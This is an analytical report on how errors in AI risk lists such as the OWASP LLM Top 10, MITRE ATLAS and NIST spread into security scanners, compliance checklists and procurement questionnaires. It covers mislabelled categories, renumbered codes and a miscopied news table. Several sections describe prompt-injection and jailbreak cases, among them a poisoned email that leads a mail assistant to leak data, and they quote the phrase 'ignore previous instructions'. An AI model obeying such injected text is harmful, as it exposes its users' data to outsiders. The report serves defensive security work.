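# How errors in AI risk lists spread into vendor tests, compliance checklists and purchasing

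## From community risk list to product test, checklist and purchase requirement

A risk taxonomy is a published list that sorts the risks of a technology into named categories. Several exist for artificial intelligence, and many of them cover large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots and behind software agents that read mail, query databases and run code. Security companies write tests to match the categories, governments and firms copy the category names into checklists, and buyers ask suppliers about them. Turning a category into a test, checklist item or purchase requirement is called operationalizing it. Each conversion can introduce an error that affects anyone who relies on the result.

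### The lists and the bodies that write them

One of the best known lists is the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation that publishes free tools and guidance on software security. It has issued a Top 10 of web application risks since 2003 and published its first LLM list in August 2023, with new editions for 2025 and 2026. OWASP (2026) credits the latest edition to hundreds of AI security experts and addresses it to developers, architects and security teams. Some of the contributors and sponsors are companies that sell AI security products. Each category has a short identifier, such as LLM06, which follows the category's rank and so can change between editions.

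OWASP cannot compel anyone to follow the list. The OECD's catalogue entry, *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, describes it as an informational resource that imposes no rules or certification requirements. OWASP calls its older web list "primarily an awareness document" and a bare minimum for anyone who insists on testing against it, because the list records risks, many of which are hard to test. Insecure design, for example, is beyond most forms of testing, and checking whether a firm's security logging works requires interviews and a sample of past incident responses. OWASP tells tool vendors to use its Application Security Verification Standard instead, and says any claim to cover the whole Top 10 is "simply untrue". These warnings concern the web list, but it is fair to infer that they also apply to the LLM list, since both consist of ten broad risks.

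The categories in the OWASP web list are broad. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a security firm's commentary on the current list, half of the ten categories now cover more than 30 entries each in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE is a catalogue of hundreds of specific software weaknesses, which programmers and tool makers use as a reference vocabulary. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains it with government funding.

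MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems for security professionals. ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and then by method, and links them to documented cases (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025, *Securing AI Systems*). It has no more legal force than CWE.

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, although some other NIST standards bind federal bodies. NIST later added a companion profile for generative AI. A separate NIST report classifies attacks on machine learning, based on a review of more than 400 references. Kiribuchi and colleagues at Japan's AI Safety Institute found this taxonomy awkward for practitioners because it sorts attacks by type of system and by the attacker's objective, which gives a single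 attack, model poisoning, three different identifiers.

Readers used these lists as test specifications and certification standards, sometimes against the authors' wishes. None of the bodies wrote its list for either purpose. OWASP's 2007 web list carried the words "This is not a standard; please don't use it as such" at the front, but people adopted it as the standard anyway, its author told the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2020).

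### Excessive Agency in five steps

A single category, Excessive Agency, can illustrate how an entry in a community risk list becomes a product test, a checklist item and a purchase requirement. The examples come from different organisations, so they show each step but do not follow one product through all of them.

The route starts with the list entry. In OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the term means a weakness that lets an LLM-based system take damaging actions in response to unexpected or manipulated output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". OWASP's illustration is a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The developer has connected it to the mailbox through a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a text that the model reads as instructions (an attack called prompt injection), and the assistant searches the inbox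 for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP names three root causes and a cure for each:

- excessive functionality: use a plug-in that can only read mail;
- excessive permissions: log in to the mail service with read-only rights;
- excessive autonomy: make the user press "send" on every message.

The weakness therefore lies in what the surrounding system allows, whatever the model does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition ranks Excessive Agency third, up from sixth, with the same three causes. Some information is already lost, because a single name covers three design faults and does not show which other systems the application can reach, although the harm depends on them.

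The next step is the vendor test. Promptfoo is an open-source scanner that sends test prompts to an AI system and reports which ones made it fail. OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation points developers to it. Promptfoo's guide to the Top 10 repeats OWASP's three causes accurately, but its *Excessive Agency Plugin* mainly checks whether a model claims to have done something it cannot do. The plugin generates requests that a text-only model cannot fulfil, such as sending an email or making a phone call, and looks for claims that the model fulfilled them. OWASP's mail assistant is a risk because it can send email. If an attacker used it to steal a message and it truthfully reported "I have forwarded your message," this check would find no false claim.

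Promptfoo also checks whether the model uses only allowed and necessary tools, which is closer to OWASP's meaning. Its *OWASP LLM Top 10* guide bundles the plugin with four other tests, one of them on access control, so the full bundle covers part of the permissions fault. Confident AI's test of the same name, *Excessive Agency*, is meant to check whether a model can resist responses or actions beyond its intended scope, and the tester can select a type of fault, such as permissions. Two scanners could therefore give the same system opposite results under the same heading. According to the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, excessive agency only surfaces when the tester attaches the agent's real tools. This step leaves out the configuration, meaning which functions the assistant has and with what rights, though an engineer could read much of that from the settings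 without sending a prompt.

The scanner then turns its results into a dashboard label. Promptfoo presents them as a "report card" that lists the OWASP categories with their severities. These labels can misdescribe the tests behind them. In its documentation for a product that builds AI agents, IBM tags one attack, "jailbreaking", with both "LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection" and "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency". A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its own safety rules. A chatbot with no tools could fail that test and be tagged with Excessive Agency even though it cannot act on anything. A reader who sees only the label also doesn't learn how many prompts were used (five, in Promptfoo's sample set-up), what they said, or how the scanner's evaluator decides whether an attack succeeded. Strands Agents' documentation sensibly cautions that a pass is "evidence, not a guarantee", but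 a label that gives only a category name and a severity doesn't include that caveat.

After the dashboard, the category appears in compliance checklists as a line that an organisation can tick. RAND, a US research institute, has published tables of security controls with the OWASP threats that each is supposed to mitigate. One control, "Restrict AI model interface access to authorized users only", lists "LLM08: Excessive Agency" among its threats. In OWASP's example, the mailbox owner is an authorised user and the attacker never logs in, so a company could truthfully tick this line and still lose the mail to the attacker. Other controls in the same tables fit the category much better, such as restricting an LLM's access to internal services. RAND uses the 2023 code without giving the year, although it does give the year for the web-interface risks listed beside it.

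The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2025) recommended that developers of LLM applications ensure the OWASP Top 10 "are mitigated", at every classification level up to top secret. The control dated from June 2024 and named no edition, so when OWASP issued a new edition late that year, the risks to mitigate changed but the control's wording did not. According to the agency's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025), it withdrew the recommendation at the end of 2025 and added eleven narrower controls on AI applications. Two of these, under the heading "Excessive agency", cover fine-grained permissions and role-based limits on access to sensitive data. An assessor can check them far more easily than whether ten risks "are mitigated". But both concern permissions, and the heading includes no controls for removing unneeded functions or requiring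 human approval, which OWASP recommends for the other two causes of excessive agency.

The last step is the buyer's questionnaire. Many American universities use a standard form, EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, in which suppliers describe their security, privacy and compliance. The 2025 version added questions specific to AI, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025). The University of Massachusetts tells suppliers that the form covers, among other things, how their AI features work, and encourages them to complete it before anyone requests it. This saves time for both sides, but the answers then describe the product in general, whereas a mail assistant's permissions depend on how each customer connects it. TrustAtlas' *LLM06*, a page on an anonymous vendor-rating site and a weak example of its kind,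 moves further from the source by tying the category to scores for a vendor's integrations, transparency and legal jurisdiction. Those scores don't show a buyer whether the assistant can send mail.

### Five errors

Conflation means treating two different risks as one category, or one risk as another. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues file MITRE's entry for jailbreaks under prompt injection, although MITRE lists the two separately.

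Mislabelling is attaching the wrong category name or identifier to a risk, test or finding, as IBM did when it tagged a jailbreaking test as Excessive Agency.

Version drift occurs when someone looks up a label from one edition of a list in a different edition. For example, the vendor FutureAGI uses LLM08, the 2023 code for Excessive Agency, to discuss the AI agents of 2026. A reader who looks up that code in the 2025 list would find vector and embedding weaknesses instead.

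A test may also measure something that is easier to observe than the risk but doesn't necessarily rise and fall with it. Promptfoo's plugin mostly scores false claims of having sent an email, while OWASP is concerned about an assistant that can actually send one.

Nominal coverage is the share of categories in a list that have at least one test. Effective coverage is the share of the failures a category describes that the tests reach and correctly detect. Coverage is inflated when a vendor or buyer mistakes the nominal figure for the effective one. For example, Promptfoo's bundle for data and model poisoning consists of general tests for harmful content, overreliance and hallucination, which could easily miss a hidden trigger that an attacker had planted in the training data.

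### The case for shared lists

The lists are still worth using, because a common name lets a buyer, a tester and an engineer talk about the same fault without first agreeing on a vocabulary. For example, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, from Google's Android Developers site, opens with OWASP's category and then explains why it matters to app developers. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes OWASP, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy in its references, so a firm that knows the names can move between the three. OWASP has also begun to publish a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's categories to another's.

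Lists may also help a market to form. Steve Wilson, who leads the LLM project, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* that when work began in spring 2023, there were a handful of open-source tools for securing LLM systems and almost no commercial ones. A year and a half later, he saw a healthy and growing range of both. Wilson has an interest in the list's success, and the boom in LLMs would have drawn vendors anyway, but the list's ten agreed headings do give tool makers a starting point.

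The plainest defence of a risk list is that it helps beginners. The 2007 web list was meant to give them a "rough map" of the places where they are most likely to get mugged, as its author put it. A team that has never heard of Excessive Agency will probably not check its mail plug-in at all. This defence holds for people who keep looking for risks after reading the list, but it is much weaker for a buyer who stops at a pass or a tick. NVISO calls it ill-advised even to order a penetration test "according to the Top 10".

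### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can study these errors in several ways, which differ in what they can establish. Comparing documents is easy and gives conclusive evidence about wording. For example, anyone can confirm that RAND's table has a code with no year, but the comparison can't establish that the missing year misled someone. Inspecting a scanner's code or documentation shows what a test sends and what counts as failure, but not how much weight customers put on the result.

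Experiments can measure how often evaluators err and how much of a risk a set of prompts covers, but the results don't transfer well to other settings. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that the usual score, the share of test prompts that make a system fail, varies from session to session and may not be reproducible. They add that it can mislead when testers compare different applications or send a banking chatbot prompts unrelated to banking.

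Incident records link risk categories to real harm, but only to harm that someone noticed and reported. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's 2026 Top 10 on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer clear cases reach a public database.

Interviews with buyers and auditors come closest to showing whether anyone relied on a faulty label, but they are limited to what people remember and will admit. Studies of audits examine third-party assurance, in which an outside body checks an AI system or its developer and reports its judgment to others. By comparing what the auditor examined with what the client later advertised, these studies can detect audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to suggest that a system is safe. The main obstacle is that researchers can study only the audits that companies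 publish or agree to open.

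## Definitions compared: prompt injection, jailbreaking and other merged categories

Comparing definitions can catch an error before anyone has built a test on it. A well-documented case is the confusion between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, kept seeing people use it to mean jailbreaking. In March 2024 he responded with a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024).

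maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his wording. Prompt injection is an attack on an application built on an LLM. It works because the application joins text from an untrusted source to the trusted instructions that the developer wrote, and sends the model both as one prompt. Jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. Willison adds a test: if the application has not joined trusted and untrusted text, the attack is not prompt injection.

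Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs all of it. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but LLMs offer no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C defines the attack much as Willison does. He attributes the mistake to developers, who treat the model's response as if a firm boundary separated their own request from the untrusted content, though current models enforce none.

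### A poisoned email and a coaxed chatbot

A stranger's email could tell a mail assistant like the one in OWASP's Excessive Agency example to add the subject lines of the user's last ten messages to its reply. This example instruction comes from *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* (Fogel, 2025). The application pastes the email below the developer's instructions, and the model follows the stranger's instruction and includes the subject lines in the reply it sends. The attacker is an outsider, and the victim is a user who did nothing unusual. The developer can defend against this in the application by stopping the assistant from sending mail without approval, or from seeing other messages while it handles a stranger's.

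Suppose someone asks a public chatbot how to build a bomb. The model refuses, so the user tells it to play a character with no rules, and it answers. The user is the attacker, and the victims are anyone the bomb might hurt and the company that runs the chatbot, whose reputation may suffer. Nobody has tampered with a document, and the chatbot has no access to email that could be removed as a defence. The model maker is mostly responsible for preventing this, by training the model to keep refusing, although the operator can also filter the output.

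A model that passes a jailbreak test could therefore fail badly on the email. It might refuse every request for bomb instructions but hand over the subject lines, because listing them is ordinary work for a mail assistant. Fogel argues that detectors can miss such requests too. Jailbreakers have to overcome the model's training, so they often use role-play, encoded text or commands to ignore earlier instructions. A detector can learn those patterns, but the subject-line request has none of them. The argument is plausible, but Fogel offers no measurements and writes for Pillar Security, a firm that sells AI security products.

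The distinction is less clear when the person typing is also the attacker. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, imagines a website that asks visitors to describe their personality and then has a model recommend a book. One visitor instead tells the model to ignore its instructions and threaten the president. Because the site combines its own instructions with the visitor's text, this is prompt injection by Willison's test. If the model's maker trained it to refuse to make threats, the visitor also needs a jailbreak. Many commercial chatbots run under hidden developer instructions, so the test counts most attacks on them as prompt injection. In these cases, it is more useful to ask whether the attacker is trying to break the developer's rules or the model maker's.

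### OWASP, MITRE and NIST

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability as user prompts altering a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways". The definition doesn't mention joined text or specify whose intentions count, so it also covers jailbreaks. OWASP notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably, then calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely.

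In the next sentence, OWASP again separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. It says developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in their instructions and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks effectively takes ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. OWASP then recommends seven measures, such as minimal access rights and human approval for risky actions, none of which changes the model's training. A team could adopt all seven and still lack the defence that OWASP considers effective against jailbreaks.

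The 2026 wording is better. It defines prompt injection as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways "the application developer did not intend", as Infosecurity Magazine reports, which at least makes clear whose intentions count. According to a guide to the new edition by Respan, a company that sells AI testing software, OWASP now treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection, where the attacker has a user's access to the model. Indirect injection covers outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. A user talking a chatbot into breaking its rules and an email carrying malicious instructions therefore fall into different subdivisions, but both have the identifier LLM01:2026, so a report that gives only the identifier doesn't show which kind of attack it covers.

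MITRE ATLAS has separate identifiers for prompt injection and jailbreaking. It defines *LLM Jailbreak* as getting past a model's safety behaviour or guardrails to obtain output that the model should withhold, either with prompts or by modifying the model's weights, for example by retraining an open model to stop refusing. Because the second method needs no prompt, jailbreaking under this definition is not just a kind of prompt injection. OWASP's 2025 page nevertheless links to the entry as "LLM Jailbreak Injection: Direct", which is not MITRE's current name for it. Fogel, in an article about terminology errors, also states that ATLAS classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. MITRE has reworded the entry over time, so Fogel may have been relying on an older version.

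The categories still overlap despite their separate identifiers, so two analysts could label the coaxed chatbot differently and both cite MITRE correctly. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* covers prompts that make a model ignore its original instructions, and mentions that attackers may use them to bypass the model's defences. Its sub-entry *Direct*, for attackers who are themselves users, gives generating harmful content as an example. MITRE also lists "ignore previous instructions", the stock phrase of prompt injection, among common jailbreak strategies.

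NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning has also changed. In January 2024, Willison criticised the edition then in use for misclassifying jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the broader heading "direct prompting attacks". Cisco explains that attackers can use these to bypass a model's defences and produce harmful output. *Hacking AI Systems*, an outline that follows the same scheme, puts jailbreaking under direct prompting attacks, keeps indirect prompt injection separate, and lists prompt injection as one technique for jailbreaking. This reverses OWASP's classification, which treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

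These boundaries could be built into software. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said its new index would make it easier for industry to build "compliance-checking products". Such a product would need a rule for classifying the attacks it detects, and that rule would differ depending on which of the three bodies' definitions it followed.

### A mistaken definition in a prize-winning paper

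Sander Schulhoff, who runs the training site Learn Prompting, has described how he put a wrong definition into the academic literature. While writing a paper about HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking LLMs that he helped to run, he could not find a good definition of prompt injection and jailbreaking, "so I made one up!" The competition reached thousands of people, and the paper won a prize at EMNLP 2023, a major conference on language processing.

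He then qualified this, saying he had read hundreds of papers and posts, including Willison's, and had spoken to Riley Goodside, who first publicised prompt injection. Some academic papers conflated the terms and others disagreed about them, so he used what looked like the community's consensus. He defined prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking as the subset that broke a company's terms of service.

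The correction came out of an argument on X. Goodside had posted an attack using invisible text, and a user called Pliny the Prompter asked whether it counted as prompt injection. Pliny had been using a definition from Lakera, a security vendor. Willison disagreed with that definition and pointed out that the HackAPrompt paper was wrong too.

Schulhoff's new definitions also have problems. In February 2024 he described jailbreaking as getting a model "to do or say unintended things through prompting", which would include the poisoned email. A revised version, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), mostly limits the term to bypassing safety mechanisms. But it also says jailbreaking means coercing a model "without any developer instructions", which would exclude attacks on any chatbot that runs under a developer's prompt.

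His account is from memory, but it is credible because he had little to gain from admitting the mistake. It shows that earlier papers contributed to the error and that a prominent paper then repeated it. The number of later authors who took the definition from him is unknown.

Similar mistakes appear in summaries of OWASP's list. A table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes LLM01 as "Direct/indirect jailbreaks" along with two other kinds of attack, but OWASP's new text places jailbreaks under direct injection only. The Japanese site TechFeed (2026) translated the phrase and credited the article. Evoke Security, a vendor, quotes OWASP's 2025 definition accurately but then restates it as tricking the model into doing what you want, which is close to the definition that Schulhoff abandoned. Computer science course notes at LMU in Los Angeles also list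 jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection.

### Whether one heading is enough

There are decent reasons to group prompt injection with jailbreaking. Both use crafted input to make a model misbehave, and attackers can combine them, for instance by hiding jailbreak phrasing in a document to make the model do something it would otherwise refuse. Learn Prompting notes that either attack can produce hate speech or bomb instructions. They may also share a mechanism. Willison has reported on research into "role confusion", in which a model identifies the speaker partly from the style of the text. An attacker can exploit this by making a prompt look like text the model treats as trusted.

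A list of ten has to group some risks together. According to Respan, OWASP put several newly recognised risks into existing entries in 2026 because thin new categories would have fragmented the list without any benefit. A single heading is probably enough for a developer who has never considered that a stranger's text could control an application.

A category that merges prompt injection with jailbreaking is much less useful to a buyer. A law firm that wants an assistant to read its clients' mail, for example, should worry mainly about malicious emails, and it needs an assistant with limited permissions. Willison's quick check, the "lethal trifecta", is that a system is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and can send information out. Removing any one of these blocks that kind of theft, but Willison warns that the check doesn't cover the other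 damage an agent can do after a prompt injection.

A school buying a homework chatbot with no tools or file access faces a different risk. An outsider could steal little through it, but pupils will try to get it to say things it shouldn't, so the school needs a model that keeps to its safety rules and a filter on the output. If both buyers ask for "protection against LLM01", a supplier could sell each one the defence the other needs and still describe it truthfully. Fogel says some product pages promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks the product covers.

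Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* blames several breaches in 2025 on the use of one defence for both attacks, but its evidence is thin. Its two cases are vulnerabilities in the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which their makers fixed. Both involved prompt injection and could have led to data theft in one case and code execution in the other, but Promptfoo gives no indication that either company had mistaken the attack for a jailbreak.

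Promptfoo also contradicts itself on whether a jailbreak can do damage beyond text. A table on its page marks tools as inaccessible to jailbreakers, but Promptfoo warns in the text that a jailbroken agent with system privileges can compromise the system. MITRE's definition supports the warning, since it includes jailbreaking a model to use its tools. If a chatbot can use tools, limiting them reduces the damage from both prompt injection and jailbreaking, and its buyer should ask about both attacks.

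### Three other categories that changed their meaning

OWASP's 2023 list had an entry called Overreliance, which is the human behavior of trusting a model's output without checking it. In 2025 OWASP replaced it with Misinformation, which is a property of the output. The two need different remedies. Grounding answers in reliable sources makes the output more accurate, whereas training users and requiring review change what people do with it.

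An invented example shows why the difference matters. One product gets 1% of its answers wrong, and its users check nothing. Another gets 5% wrong, but its users catch nine errors out of ten. For every 1,000 answers, the first group acts on ten errors and the second on five. A test of accuracy alone would rank the first product higher, even though its users act on twice as many errors.

The 2026 edition brings reliance back under the name Misinformation, which now covers wrong or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a security training company, explains that misinformation stopped being a problem of user trust once model output began to drive tool calls and feed other agents. This is a good reason to drop the old name, since there may be no human in the process to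 over-rely on the output. But the harm still depends on a person or system acting on the error, and a hallucination test doesn't measure whether that happens.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that files a critical ticket for a security flaw that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. More accurate output would prevent this. Requiring a person to confirm critical tickets would also prevent it, but OWASP lists missing human approval under Excessive Agency.

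Unbounded Consumption combines problems that were less closely related. OWASP created it in 2025 by widening Model Denial of Service to include runaway costs and merging it with Model Theft. In the 2026 edition, the entry covers applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled inference (running the model). Attackers can use this to take the service down, run up an enormous bill, or clone the model by training a copy on its answers. The grouping has some logic, because limiting each user's requests makes all three attacks harder.

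The quota can stop a flood of requests that would crash the service, but a few very expensive requests may stay under it and still produce a ruinous bill, which is why OWASP now also calls for spending caps. An attacker trying to clone the model can stay under both limits by spreading queries over many accounts and weeks. Invicti reports that OWASP now frames the entry around "cost asymmetry", in which the attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation. This framing fits attacks that run up the bill, but it has little to do with cloning, where the attacker wants the answers and may be willing to pay for them.

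The victims can differ too. An outage hurts customers and a high computing bill hurts whoever pays it, but if the application runs on a rented model, cloning may mainly hurt the model's developer. Copying the model's files from a server requires no inference, so that kind of theft falls outside the definition. A buyer who reads "Unbounded Consumption: passed" cannot tell whether anyone considered theft.

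The third change widened OWASP's 2025 category for leakage of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The 2026 entry, Hidden Context Exposure, covers everything the application shows the model but not the user. According to Respan, this includes retrieved policy documents, workflow rules and the technical descriptions of the model's tools. The wider category is more useful to an engineer, because a leaked tool description can help an attacker more than a leaked greeting. But a test that only tries to extract the system prompt covers less of the category than it did in 2025.

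The wider entry also overlaps more with other entries. Invicti describes exposure as an amplifier of other risks because leaked rules help an attacker write a better injection and leaked tool descriptions increase the danger from excessive agency. A password in the hidden context also counts as Sensitive Information Disclosure.

MITRE lists system prompt extraction and data leakage separately. *Extract LLM System Prompt* covers only the prompt, which an attacker can obtain by injection or from a configuration file, while *LLM Data Leakage* covers private and proprietary information. MITRE also regards system prompts as valuable intellectual property, whereas OWASP tells developers never to treat them as secret. A product that reveals its prompt on request could therefore be a serious finding under MITRE's view and close to harmless under OWASP's.

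### Attacks, weaknesses and harms in one list

Much of this overlap arises because OWASP's ten entries are not all the same kind of thing. The table below roughly sorts the 2026 entries by what their names refer to, though one or two could arguably go in a different group.

| What the name refers to | Entries in the 2026 list |
|---|---|
| An attack | Prompt Injection; Data and Model Poisoning |
| A weakness in the system | Excessive Agency; Unbounded Consumption; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses; Improper Output Handling |
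| A harmful result | Sensitive Information Disclosure; Misinformation; Hidden Context Exposure |
| A place where faults enter | Supply Chain |

The poisoned email fits three of these entries because they describe successive stages of the same event. It is Prompt Injection because the model followed a stranger's text, Excessive Agency because the assistant could send mail without approval, and Sensitive Information Disclosure because confidential subject lines leaked.

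OWASP's separate list for AI agents can add a fourth. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* files MemoryTrap, an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, under Memory and Context Poisoning because the malicious text stayed in the agent's memory and could influence later work. But the 2026 LLM list includes persistent memory among the routes for prompt injection.

This overlap does little harm in a list meant as a reminder and may even help, since a developer who misses the problem under one heading might notice it under another. It matters more when someone counts incidents or test results by category, because the totals depend on which stage they chose to label.

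The label can also affect what a developer fixes. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that around 95% of the time the actual vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection, and that the injection itself may be unavoidable. The figure is a rough personal estimate from someone who earns money by reporting such flaws. Still, a developer who files the email theft under Prompt Injection may spend weeks on a better filter, whereas the heading Excessive Agency would point to a permission they could remove. Thacker says the confusion already leads developers to prioritise the wrong fixes and costs the people who report these flaws money.

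## Editions compared: how OWASP's numbers changed meaning

Even a well-defined category can mislead people if its code changes, and OWASP's codes change whenever it reorders its LLM list. The table below compares the three editions. The 2023 names come from version 1.1, which OWASP (2023) published that October, and the 2025 names come from OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*. The 2026 order comes from a summary that SC Media, a trade publication, produced in partnership with the OWASP project.

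| Code | 2023 (v1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
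| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

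All ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list carried over to the 2026 list, as Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, points out. OWASP renamed only one of them, but it changed the numbers of eight. Only LLM01 and LLM02 still refer to the same risks as they did in July 2026.

Only LLM01 refers to the same risk in all three editions. Every code from LLM03 to LLM10 has had three different names. For two of them, the change from 2023 to 2025 was smaller than it looks, because Misinformation replaced Overreliance at LLM09 and Unbounded Consumption absorbed Model Theft at LLM10. The 2026 edition assigned both codes to unrelated risks.

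Even LLM01 has changed meaning slightly. In version 1.1, OWASP wrote that direct prompt injections are "also known as 'jailbreaking'". By 2026, it treated jailbreaking as only one kind of direct injection. Someone looking up an LLM01 finding from 2023 would find the right entry but might misjudge which attack the tester had tried.

### LLM06 in a ticket, a test and a questionnaire

LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. The remedies for these risks have little in common. For disclosure, OWASP's 2023 summary recommended cleaning the data and setting strict user policies. The remedies for excessive agency are removing functions and permissions or adding human approval. For unbounded consumption, they are quotas and spending caps.

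Suppose a tester examined a shop's support chatbot in early 2024, found that it revealed other customers' addresses, and logged "LLM06, high severity, open". An engineer who looked up the code a year later might remove some of the chatbot's tools, and one who looked it up in late 2026 might cap its spending, but the chatbot could still reveal addresses after either change.

A one-sentence description in the ticket would prevent this. The code is more misleading where the description is missing, as in a spreadsheet column or a chart for the board. Suppose the shop logged 12 LLM06 findings under the 2023 edition, 5 under the 2025 edition and 9 under the 2026 edition. A chart of LLM06 over time would seem to show one problem shrinking and then returning, although each count was of a different problem.

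A correct test tag can become wrong when OWASP renumbers its list. Suppose a scanner's maker tagged every test with a 2025 code but no edition year, then updated the dashboard's category names to the 2026 edition without changing the tags. Results from the excessive agency tests would now appear under Unbounded Consumption, so a buyer could read that a product withstands runaway costs when nobody had sent it an expensive request. Results from the supply chain tests would appear under Excessive Agency, now LLM03. Eight of the ten results would be under the wrong name, but nominal coverage would stay at 100% because every category would still have a test attached to it.

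Questionnaires have the same weakness. AI Posture Check's *The OWASP LLM Top 10* assigns blocks of its questions to the codes, such as questions 11 to 15 to LLM01, but does not give the codes a year. It lists LLM03 as Supply Chain, so it follows the 2025 list, and a supplier's answers under that code would concern where its models and training data came from. A buyer who filed the answers by code and consulted the 2026 list would think the supplier had dealt with Excessive Agency.

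TrustAtlas' *LLM10* covers Unbounded Consumption and names the 2025 edition in its heading. But it invites buyers to copy its questions into requests for proposals and due-diligence forms, and they may leave out the heading with the year. LLM10 now means Improper Output Handling, where an application passes on the model's output unchecked and a browser or database runs it as code. A supplier with excellent rate limits could therefore get a good mark for Improper Output Handling, which rate limits do nothing to prevent.

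### A miscopied table

OWASP released the 2026 edition at the start of August and reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours (OWASP, 2026). Other people learned of it from the news. On 6 August, Cyber Security News published an article with a table of the new list in which only the first three of the ten codes are right.

| Code | OWASP's 2026 entry | Entry in Cyber Security News | Edition in which the code had that meaning |
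|---|---|---|---|
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | Data and Model Poisoning | 2025 |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | Improper Supply Chain | 2023 |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | Insecure Output Handling | none |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | Vector and Memory Flaws | none |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | Misinformation | none |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure | none |
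| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | Unbounded Consumption | 2025 |

As the last column shows, four of the seven pairings never appeared in any edition, so the list wasn't simply pasted from an old one. The names are also mixed. "Insecure Output Handling" is the 2023 name, while "Improper Supply Chain" seems to combine two real entries. It is unclear how the mistake happened.

The article's text contradicts its table. The text correctly reports that Improper Output Handling dropped to tenth place, but the table lists it as LLM06. The text is also right that Unbounded Consumption rose four places, but the table leaves it at its old position, LLM10. A careful reader could notice these contradictions without opening OWASP's document, but someone who only wanted the codes would probably copy the table.

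The Japanese site TechFeed did copy the error. It names Cyber Security News as its source in the opening line and directs readers there for details, so the error is easy to trace. The English article's discussion of the rankings gave codes only for Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency, and both were correct. TechFeed made the error worse by adding more codes from the article's table to its own sentences. It says that "Unbounded Consumption (LLM10)" rose four places and that "Insecure Output Handling (LLM06)" fell to tenth. The number in each code is the risk's rank, so both statements contradict themselves.

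TechFeed's table depends entirely on the English one, so it adds no evidence for the codes, although a reader who found them in two outlets and two languages might take the second as confirmation of the first. Readers would find it harder to discount a summary that did not name its source.

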